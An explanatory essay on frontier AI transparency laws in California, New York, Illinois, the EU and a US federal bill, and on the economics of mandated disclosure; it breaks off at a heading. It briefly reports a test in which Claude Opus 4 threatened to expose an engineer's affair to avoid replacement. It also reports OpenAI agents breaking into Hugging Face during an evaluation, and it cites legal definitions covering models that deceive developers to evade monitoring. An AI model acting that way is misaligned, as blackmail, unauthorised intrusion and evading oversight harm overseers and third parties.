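# Mandatory transparency duties for frontier AI developers and who they protect

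## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and to whom the laws apply

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they test for serious dangers and what they do about the dangers they find, and to tell a government when something goes badly wrong. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws, and a bill is before the US Congress. The three state laws let a developer decide how much danger is acceptable, as long as it publishes that decision and keeps to it. Anyone designing or judging such a duty therefore needs to know who is safer when a developer must publish its safety tests.

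### The basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. One example is Anthropic's Mythos, whose announcement in April 2026 changed the tone of the debate in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's hacking abilities unprecedented. Because capability is hard to define in a statute and computing operations are easier to count, the US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

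A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to misbehave, or whether people can get around its safeguards. To measure hacking ability, an evaluator might put the model inside a sealed copy of a company's network, tell it to reach a particular file, and count the steps it completes without help.

The developer responds to the result according to its safety framework, a published account of the dangers it tests for, the level at which it acts, and the measures it then takes. Anthropic has had such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. Under the policy, it released the model with tighter security and extra safeguards against such requests.

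Developers usually publish test results in a system card, their own report on a model's tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4 is more than a hundred pages long. Among other things, it describes a staged scenario in which the model learned from a fictional company's email that an engineer was about to replace it, and threatened to expose the engineer's affair. The state laws require a "transparency report" with each new model, but a developer may put the required items in its system card instead of a separate document.

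Developers must report certain incidents to officials after they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluation group METR described in an investigation that August. Incident reporting duties are meant for events roughly like this one, but the state definitions are narrow enough that they may not cover it.

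### From voluntary promises to law

For some years these disclosures were voluntary. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a means of shutting the model down and a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected, among other things, that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which might make the public feel safe while a smaller, specialised model caused harm.

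Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would continue to run their own safety work but would have to disclose it, and outsiders could check those disclosures through independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, drew on the report for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation. The law firm Goodwin describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier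 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The legislature gave its reasons in the findings at the head of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Consistency was therefore part of the case for making disclosure mandatory. SB 53 adopted the report's ideas on incidents and whistleblowers but left out audits, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It also kept a size test, which Newsom had complained about a year before.

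New York softened its bill in much the same way. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed in June 2025 also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire original article. The replacement has no such ban, and most of its text follows California's act nearly word for word.

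Illinois came third, and its law moved slightly back toward verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it is the first US state AI law to require developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. The bill passed the House unanimously, and five Republicans voted against it in the Senate. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Their support may mean that the law requires little of them, or that they want their rivals held to what they already do.

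### Four laws compared

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers many kinds of AI products, and one part deals with general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act defines developers' duties in fairly general terms. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

The state entries in the table come from the acts themselves, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The list of European documents is based on the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and the Code, and the European fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

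| Law | Who is covered | Kinds of document | Deadline for reporting incidents | Audits | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
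| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts filed with the state | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly, by an independent third party | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit |
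| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; notice to the Commission; under the Code, a safety framework and a model report for the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No yearly audit duty; the Commission can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

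The laws in California, New York and Illinois sort developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and must publish a short transparency report (release date, languages, intended uses and so on), report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, must also publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. California's penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish, fails to report or departs from its own framework, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A smaller developer that fails to report a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law in all three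 states but doesn't face these fines.

Revenue indicates how much paperwork a company can handle, but it is a rather poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing falls below the revenue threshold, however capable its models are. A small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company does not, because the laws count affiliates together. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

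The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, and crossing it creates only a presumption. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026, includes the provision that lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. Some such power is close to essential, because when developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computation, a fixed threshold misses models as dangerous as those it once caught. California gives its Department of Technology the weaker task of recommending new definitions to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027.

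The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on its severity. A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The American laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report when it learns more.

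In California, the period for reporting an incident begins when the developer discovers it. In New York and Illinois, the period can begin once the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished.

### The federal bills and the dispute over state law

As of December 2026, no federal statute imposes such duties, and the main dispute is over how a federal law would affect the state ones. Congress can preempt state law, which means it can displace state rules on a subject and bar new ones.

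In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to write and carry out risk management plans before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre for AI standards. In return, it would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

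The draft's preemption of state law reached well beyond safety frameworks. Trahan's office said it would have overridden a Californian law on disclosing summaries of training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

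The sponsors came back with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one supporter pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret.

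The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats much of the state laws, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the published framework, but it defines large developers differently. A developer qualifies if, over the preceding 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to who is building dangerous models, and the new test would cover many laboratories that have money but few customers, though not those with no sales. All large developers would need a yearly audit. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

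The bill oddly lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must consider gains in efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds.

Beyond transparency, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Trahan's office, the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The summary also says that no state or locality could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The effect of this bar on state rules depends heavily on what counts as new. California's duties were already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, while New York's begin in January 2027 and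 the Illinois audit begins in 2028.

The usual argument for preemption, that developers cannot sensibly follow different rules in every state, is weak against the current laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three use the same thresholds and require nearly the same contents in the framework, and a developer that meets the Illinois requirements comes close to meeting the other two. Each state also allows some compliance through federal rules. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one, and New York asks only for copies of the reports. Illinois allows this for its whole act if the federal rules include comparable audits.

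The argument is stronger against laws that states have not yet written, because those laws may not copy California's. But blocking future laws would also do the most harm. If models from smaller companies become dangerous, as California's legislators thought possible, a bar on new obligations would stop California from passing the further law they had in mind, and everyone would have to wait for Congress. A federal minimum that allows stronger state laws would avoid this, though it would leave some duplication. One proposal now under discussion takes that form. Anthropic has drafted its own bill.

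### Whose harm the laws are about

Catastrophic risk, the term on which all three state laws rest, has a precise and rather high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

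- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose someone uses a model to make a virus and releases it in an airport. The attacker is the model's only user here, and the people who fall ill may never have used a chatbot. Similarly, the victims of an AI-run attack on a hospital's computers are patients. Both are harms to third parties, like pollution from a factory, rather than harms to users from a faulty product.

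Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand users bad advice about drug doses, one at a time, and all of them end up in hospital. That is twenty times the law's figure of 50, but the harm did not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the law's list of conduct. The developer's framework therefore does not have to mention this danger, though other law, such as consumer protection or negligence law, may well apply.

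The European rules cover a wider range of harms. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* page defines systemic risk to include actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the Code, a developer must report serious harm to a single person's health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Harm to a person using the product can therefore require a report in the EU but not in California.

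The state definitions of a critical safety incident are also narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Short of an actual catastrophe, the only incident reportable without such harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control, so it would also cover near misses. For anyone drafting an incident duty, this choice matters more than the one between 72 hours and 15 days, because the deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

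People who use the models differ widely in what they could do with a safety framework or a system card. An unsophisticated user is someone who uses an AI product without the time or knowledge to find, understand and act on technical safety information. The term doesn't imply low intelligence, since it covers a surgeon who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, and most people who work on AI when they use a product outside their speciality. A sophisticated user can interpret the information and act on it. This is typically a large business customer, such as a bank whose security staff read the system card before the bank builds a model into its customer service. Such a bank is also a deployer, an organisation that builds a frontier model into its own product or work. Intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers, rating bodies and regulators, read disclosures and pass on what they learn or act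 on it for others.

A customer who understands a warning about a faulty product can buy something else. Understanding a warning helps less with the dangers that the state laws single out, because switching to a different model doesn't make a customer any less likely to catch an engineered virus. If a published framework protects customers from that, it does so by changing what the developer does, or what a government does about the developer, whether or not customers read it.

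## Deciding how a disclosure is supposed to protect people

A published test result makes people safer only when someone acts on it. Anyone drafting a disclosure duty has to decide who that should be, because shoppers and prosecutors mostly need different facts.

### Five routes from a published fact to a safer person

Suppose a developer writes in its system card that its new model corrected several mistakes in a plan for growing a dangerous virus. The table lists five ways publishing facts like this could protect someone.

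| Route | Who must read | What the reader must be able to do | Is a non-user protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users choose better | Ordinary users and business customers | Compare models, then switch or use one more carefully | Hardly |
| Intermediaries warn or act for others | Journalists, researchers, rating bodies | Interpret the result and reach people who can take precautions | Yes, if the precautions cover them |
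| Developers improve because they are watched | Anyone whose reaction could cost the developer something | Notice differences between developers, and changes over time | Yes, if the watchers care about non-users |
| A published promise becomes enforceable | Officials who can seek a penalty | Compare the promise with what the developer did | Yes, as far as the promise goes |
| Governments learn what to regulate | Agencies and legislators | Understand the evidence and pass or change rules | Yes, but late |

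Users' choices offer the least protection against someone who wants a model's help making a virus, because he won't stop using the model. They work better when the user bears the harm. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot gives bad advice about drug doses can stop asking it about drugs.

Intermediaries can do more than issue warnings. A company that makes DNA to order might read a model's system card and check its orders more strictly, which would protect people who have never heard of the model.

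A developer may also add safeguards before it publishes a result because its managers expect bad headlines, resignations or awkward questions from a large customer. This works even if only a few people read the disclosure, as long as those readers can hurt the developer.

A developer's safety framework contains promises as well as facts. If a law requires the developer to follow its framework, an official can compare its conduct with its promises and seek a fine if it breaks them. But the official has to know what happened inside the company, which usually means an employee or auditor has to report it. Because the developer writes its own promises, the threat of a fine also gives it a reason to promise little.

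A developer can inform a government without publishing anything. California's summaries of risks from internal use, for example, go only to the state. Informing a government is probably the slowest of the five routes, because officials have to understand the evidence before legislators can act on it.

### Why sellers might disclose without being forced

If sellers would reveal the important facts anyway, a disclosure law would add only paperwork. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argue that sellers would. Both assume that a seller can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check claims or the law punishes false ones.

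Suppose a product is equally likely to be good, middling or bad. A buyer who knew which it was would pay $100, $40 or $10, respectively. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free.

1. If the seller says nothing and the buyer infers nothing from that, the buyer offers the average of the three values, $50. A seller with a good product does better by proving it and collecting $100.
2. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller's product is not good. Silence is now worth the average of $40 and $10, which is $25. A seller with a middling product, who would have been happy with $50, now gains by proving its quality and collecting $40.
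3. Only a seller with a bad product has no reason to speak. Buyers therefore treat silence as proof of the worst and offer $10.

The same reasoning applies to vague claims. In Grossman's example, a seller of apples announces that a box holds at least six. Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Grossman shows that the result holds even for a monopolist the buyer deals with only once, as long as the buyer thinks through the seller's motives. Under these assumptions, a law against lying is enough. The state AI laws already ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so if the assumptions held for frontier models, the laws' other publication duties would be redundant.

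The major AI developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required it, which fits the theory. But California's legislators found the reporting inconsistent and incomplete. The theory has trouble explaining this, since it predicts that buyers would punish every gap.

### Where the argument breaks down

The chain depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. Suppose 80% of buyers don't, and still offer a silent seller $50, while the other 20% offer $10. A silent seller then collects $42 on average. The seller of a middling product would get $40 by proving its quality, so that seller stays quiet, and the seller of a bad product collects more than four times what the product is worth.

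Real people do seem to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would instead guess 3, the average.

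Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown. Senders who expected lenient guesses took advantage by withholding more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust among players who did not get repeated feedback. That matters a lot for AI because people who use a chatbot every day get plenty of feedback on whether it is slow or muddles dates, but almost none on whether it could help to make a weapon, which would be dangerous to learn from experience. The players also knew that a number existed and that the sender had seen it. Most chatbot users don't know which safety evaluations a developer might have run, so they don't know which missing results should make them suspicious.

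Milgrom states that his result requires the buyer to be able to detect when the seller is holding something back, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also worked out what happens when the buyer can take in only a few facts. If a seller has forty test results and the buyer can absorb five, the seller reports the five most favourable. A careful buyer assumes that each of the other thirty-five is no better than the worst of those five, but doesn't learn what they are.

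According to a VoxEU article, policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company leaves something out. A mandatory list of topics helps with this, because readers notice a blank space under a required heading much more easily than a topic nobody mentioned. The list works at least as well for expert readers as for customers.

Cost can also stop the chain partway. Suppose a seller in the example must pay $20 to prove its quality, perhaps to an outside testing firm. The good seller still gains, netting $80. The middling seller would net $20, less than the $25 it gets by staying silent. So it stays silent along with the bad seller, and even perfectly rational buyers can't tell the two apart.

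Some claims are hard to prove no matter how much someone spends trying. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon is similar, because testers who find no such ability may not have looked hard enough.

Grossman's answer for such cases is a warranty. A car maker can't easily prove that its cars are well built, but anyone can see when one breaks down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. Buyers should conclude that a maker who offers less than a full warranty expects breakdowns. Warranties don't work as well for catastrophic risk. The damages from an engineered epidemic would bankrupt any company that had promised to pay them, and most of the victims would never have bought anything from it. An enforceable safety framework is somewhat like a warranty. It has the advantage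 that a developer can be fined for breaking its promises before anybody is hurt, but a developer that keeps a weak promise owes no fine even if disaster follows.

The most serious problem is that the theory includes only a buyer and a seller. A safeguard might cost a developer $5 per customer and prevent $60 of expected harm to strangers and $1 to the customer. A fully informed but selfish customer would pay $1 more for it, so the developer would lose $4 on every sale by adding it. Better information would not change this, because the customer isn't mistaken about anything.

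Some customers care about strangers, and a bank cares about its reputation, so the real premium is probably higher than $1. The premium can also be negative, because some honest virologists would pay more for a model that answers questions about viruses than for one that refuses them. A developer with many such customers will readily prove how rarely its model refuses. Market pressure leads developers to disclose the facts that buyers value, and for frontier AI those overlap only partly with the facts that keep other people safe. This seems to be the best economic reason for compulsory disclosure, although it also means that requiring disclosure to customers won't do much on its own.

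### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Lawmakers like to require disclosure. According to a count reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government alone adopted 133 measures between 1996 and 2005 that made businesses or public agencies disclose information about their performance. But in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that requiring specialists to inform laypeople has failed for decades, in every field and format, and that nobody can fix it.

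Their explanation starts with the fact that people don't read disclosures, because the documents describe complicated matters in complicated language and most people would rather do something else. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their book, cites their example of the judge Richard Posner, who admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them. People who do read disclosures often cannot interpret them because they lack expertise, which was the reason for requiring disclosure in the first place.

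Each notice also competes with all the others for readers' attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload (too much information in one document) from accumulation (too many documents). After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed an improved mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. But at closing, the borrower receives it with about fifty other forms, in a stack that can exceed a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes a few more animals. No lawmaker has the authority to reduce the total number of notices.

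An extra notice can reduce what people understand. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) describes an experiment by Cornelia Pechmann using an advertisement in which UPS truthfully claimed to be cheaper than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Many viewers wrongly assumed that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5:00 in the afternoon. A disclaimer cut the share with that false belief from 37% to 29%, but it also cut the share who correctly understood the morning price from 47% to 33%.

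Craswell counts nine steps in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of what has to go right for a disclosure to work, from lawmakers identifying a real problem to readers analysing the facts correctly. In four of these steps, readers must find the information, understand it, remember it and draw the right conclusion. If half of readers manage each of these four, and managing one doesn't make them more likely to manage the next, about 6% manage all four.

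The few people who use disclosures may not be those who most need protection. A critical essay in The Regulatory Review on the book points out that disclosure widens inequality when better-off consumers use the information to get better deals or avoid harm and disadvantaged ones don't. For AI, the likely beneficiaries are companies that employ people to read system cards.

Disclosure might still protect people if experts read the documents on their behalf. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) accept that such intermediaries are useful but deny that they need mandated disclosure, and call them largely substitutes for it. Restaurant reviewers, for instance, can learn about restaurants by eating in them.

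Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it helps people make good decisions. Their case against mandated disclosure looks strong when applied to lay readers of system cards, because a card of more than a hundred pages is about as long as the stack of disclosures for a mortgage and harder to understand. But most of the ways a safety framework could protect someone don't depend on helping people make better decisions.

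### What disclosure can do when few people understand it

Craswell says he agrees with roughly 85% of their argument but disagrees about what counts as success. He calls a disclosure "static" if it aims to help people choose among the products already on sale, and "dynamic" if it aims to make sellers improve those products.

The two goals require different things of the reader. A static disclosure succeeds by bringing a buyer's estimate of a product's safety closer to its true safety. A dynamic one succeeds by making the estimate respond more accurately to changes, so that when true safety moves by one unit, the estimate moves by closer to one unit.

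Suppose a product scores 60 out of 100 for safety and buyers believe it scores 80. The maker improves it to 70, and buyers now believe it scores 90. They are still wrong by 20 points, but the maker gets full credit for the improvement and has a reason to make another. Now suppose buyers correctly believe the score is 60 but wouldn't notice if it rose to 70. The maker has no reason to improve the product, so the score stays at 60 and the buyers' belief stays accurate.

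A disclosure can serve one goal and damage the other. Craswell imagines a law that puts the same warning about sodium on every packet of food. Shoppers might learn that sodium is dangerous but pay less attention to which brands contain less of it. A standard notice under every chatbot saying that AI makes mistakes may well work the same way. It tells people something true about chatbots in general but gives no developer a reason to build a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than its rivals.

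Some of Craswell's better evidence that sellers respond to disclosure comes from cigarettes. Popular magazines published each brand's tar and nicotine levels from about 1950 to 1954, and manufacturers advertised them from 1958 to 1960. The figures were not readily available between those periods, or from 1960 until 1963. Average levels tended to fall in the years with disclosure and to stop falling in the years without it. Public attitudes to smoking shifted steadily in one direction throughout, so they can't easily explain why the decline stopped and started. Few smokers could have said what "tar" consisted of. Craswell also notes that low-tar cigarettes are still dangerous, so manufacturers had improved the published figures more than they had improved anyone's health. AI developers who compete on a published safety score could likewise improve the score more than they improve safety.

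Craswell also cites salad dressing. After US nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, high-fat dressings lost market share much faster than before, even though another study found that only 22% of patients could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. Craswell treats this as a dynamic effect, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the change in market share might only mean that shoppers chose differently among the same products. The evidence on his third case, restaurant hygiene grades, is mixed. One study found that grades in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by as much as 20%, but a later one found essentially no benefit from grading in New York, San Diego and other cities.

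So disclosure sometimes changes what sellers do, even when few buyers understand the details. Craswell's point about degree applies here too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider see a failure if only 6% of buyers can use a disclosure, but a seller who might lose 6% of its sales may decide to improve. Whether a small group of informed buyers protects the rest is a separate empirical question. Bubb concludes, rightly it seems, that each disclosure should be tested, instead of assuming that all of them work or that none do.

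Buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, even if they can judge it accurately, so a disclosure about catastrophic risk should not depend on them. A developer could respond instead to the judgments of people with other reasons to care, such as officials, journalists, investors and its own staff. A disclosure written for them can be long and technical, but it has to let them compare one developer with another and this year's model with last year's.

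The claim that intermediaries can manage without a mandate is also much weaker for frontier models than for restaurants. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale. But unless the developer discloses it, neither they nor rating bodies can see what the developer's own tests showed before release, how the model behaved without its safeguards, or what a model used only inside the company does. The essay in The Regulatory Review makes a similar point about drug companies, which sometimes withhold the results of unfavourable trials. Large customers can bargain for information, but they will ask for what matters to their own business.

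That essay also calls disclosure a fig leaf for not regulating, which lets legislators pretend to have solved a problem and move on. This complaint applies more directly to the state AI laws, though California's history only partly fits it. The transparency law came a year after the stricter SB 1047, but the governor had already vetoed that bill, and the legislators accepted that further laws might be needed. The disclosures could inform any later laws if somebody in government reads them for that purpose.

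### Getting a disclosure into people's routines

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international transparency policies and reached a more mixed view than Ben-Shahar and Schneider. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for, but that some policies worked. On the website of the Transparency Policy Project, which they direct, they say that a policy succeeds only if the new information becomes part of the decision-making routines of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it, and changes both groups' behaviour in the intended direction.

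A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door shows how disclosure can protect people. Diners who see a poor grade while choosing where to eat can go elsewhere, and an owner who connects the lost business with the grade has a reason to clean the kitchen before the next inspection. The grade would have little effect if the county posted it only on its website, where few diners would look it up, or if the restaurant were the only one in an airport terminal, so diners had no alternative. The Transparency Policy Project lists the usual obstacles as people's cognitive limits, firms that game the system and the lack of real choice.

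A disclosure that becomes part of neither routine still does harm. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the closing chapter of the book, describes organisations that spend millions of dollars on information nobody can use, and city residents who learn to ignore government alerts and may then ignore an accurate one.

On the developer's side, the condition is met if the people deciding on a release see the safety evaluations beforehand and at least one of them can block the release because of the results. If compliance staff write the system card after that decision, the developer can meet every legal deadline without changing anything it decides. Those drafting the law can influence this by requiring the framework to state who decides and on what evidence, although a company can also reduce that requirement to filling in a form.

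Readers differ much more in whether they have a routine for using disclosures. A bank that reviews the security of every product it buys can include a system card in that review. A legislature can create a routine for officials by statute, as California did when it required its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year. It can't do this for someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday. Nothing she does would normally lead her to a system card, so any fact meant to influence her would have to appear on the screen where she types.

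## Testing whether ordinary users find, understand and use disclosures

A disclosure can change an ordinary user's choice only if she finds it, reads it, understands it, has an alternative, and chooses that alternative. Researchers have tested all of these steps, but mostly on software licences, privacy policies, gift cards and restaurants, and hardly at all on AI safety documents. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) reduces the steps to two conditions: the disclosure must make more people read the terms, and reading them must affect what people decide.

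### Finding the document

Software licences, like system cards, are long documents a click or two away from the product. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of them read only a small part of it. An earlier working paper with the same title, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), counted a licence as opened if it stayed on the screen for at least one second. The share was just as small, and it stayed small however easy the licence was to reach.

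A company called PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence promising a reward to anyone who read it and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

Few people open licences. In the working paper, older and richer shoppers did so more often, and shoppers were more likely to check the terms of small companies and of slightly suspicious products such as freeware. Trusting a large company's reputation saves time and may well be sensible, but if people treat AI the same way, they will pay the least attention to the safety documents of the best-known developers, which tend to have the most capable models.

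Economists have long argued that most buyers don't need to read the terms, because an "informed minority" who do read them protects everyone. If enough buyers walk away from bad terms, a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer good terms to all. How many readers are enough depends on what the good terms cost the seller. Suppose a program earns $50 per copy, and promising proper support would cost $10 per copy. If two of 1,000 buyers read the licence and leave because it lacks the promise, the seller loses $100, while making the promise would cost $10,000. To break even on the promise, the seller would need 200 such readers, a fifth of its buyers.

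Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation using an estimate of the actual cost of maintenance and support. They concluded that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer those services, and that this would probably hold even with 10 to 100 times as many readers. So a seller that stands to lose 6% of its sales might make a cheap improvement but not an expensive one. The researchers add that sellers may still offer decent terms to protect their reputation, even if nobody reads the licence.

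Sometimes there is no document to find. Australian policy requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found statements for 101 and none for the other 72. Unlike most citizens, they knew exactly what to search for.

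### Reading and understanding it

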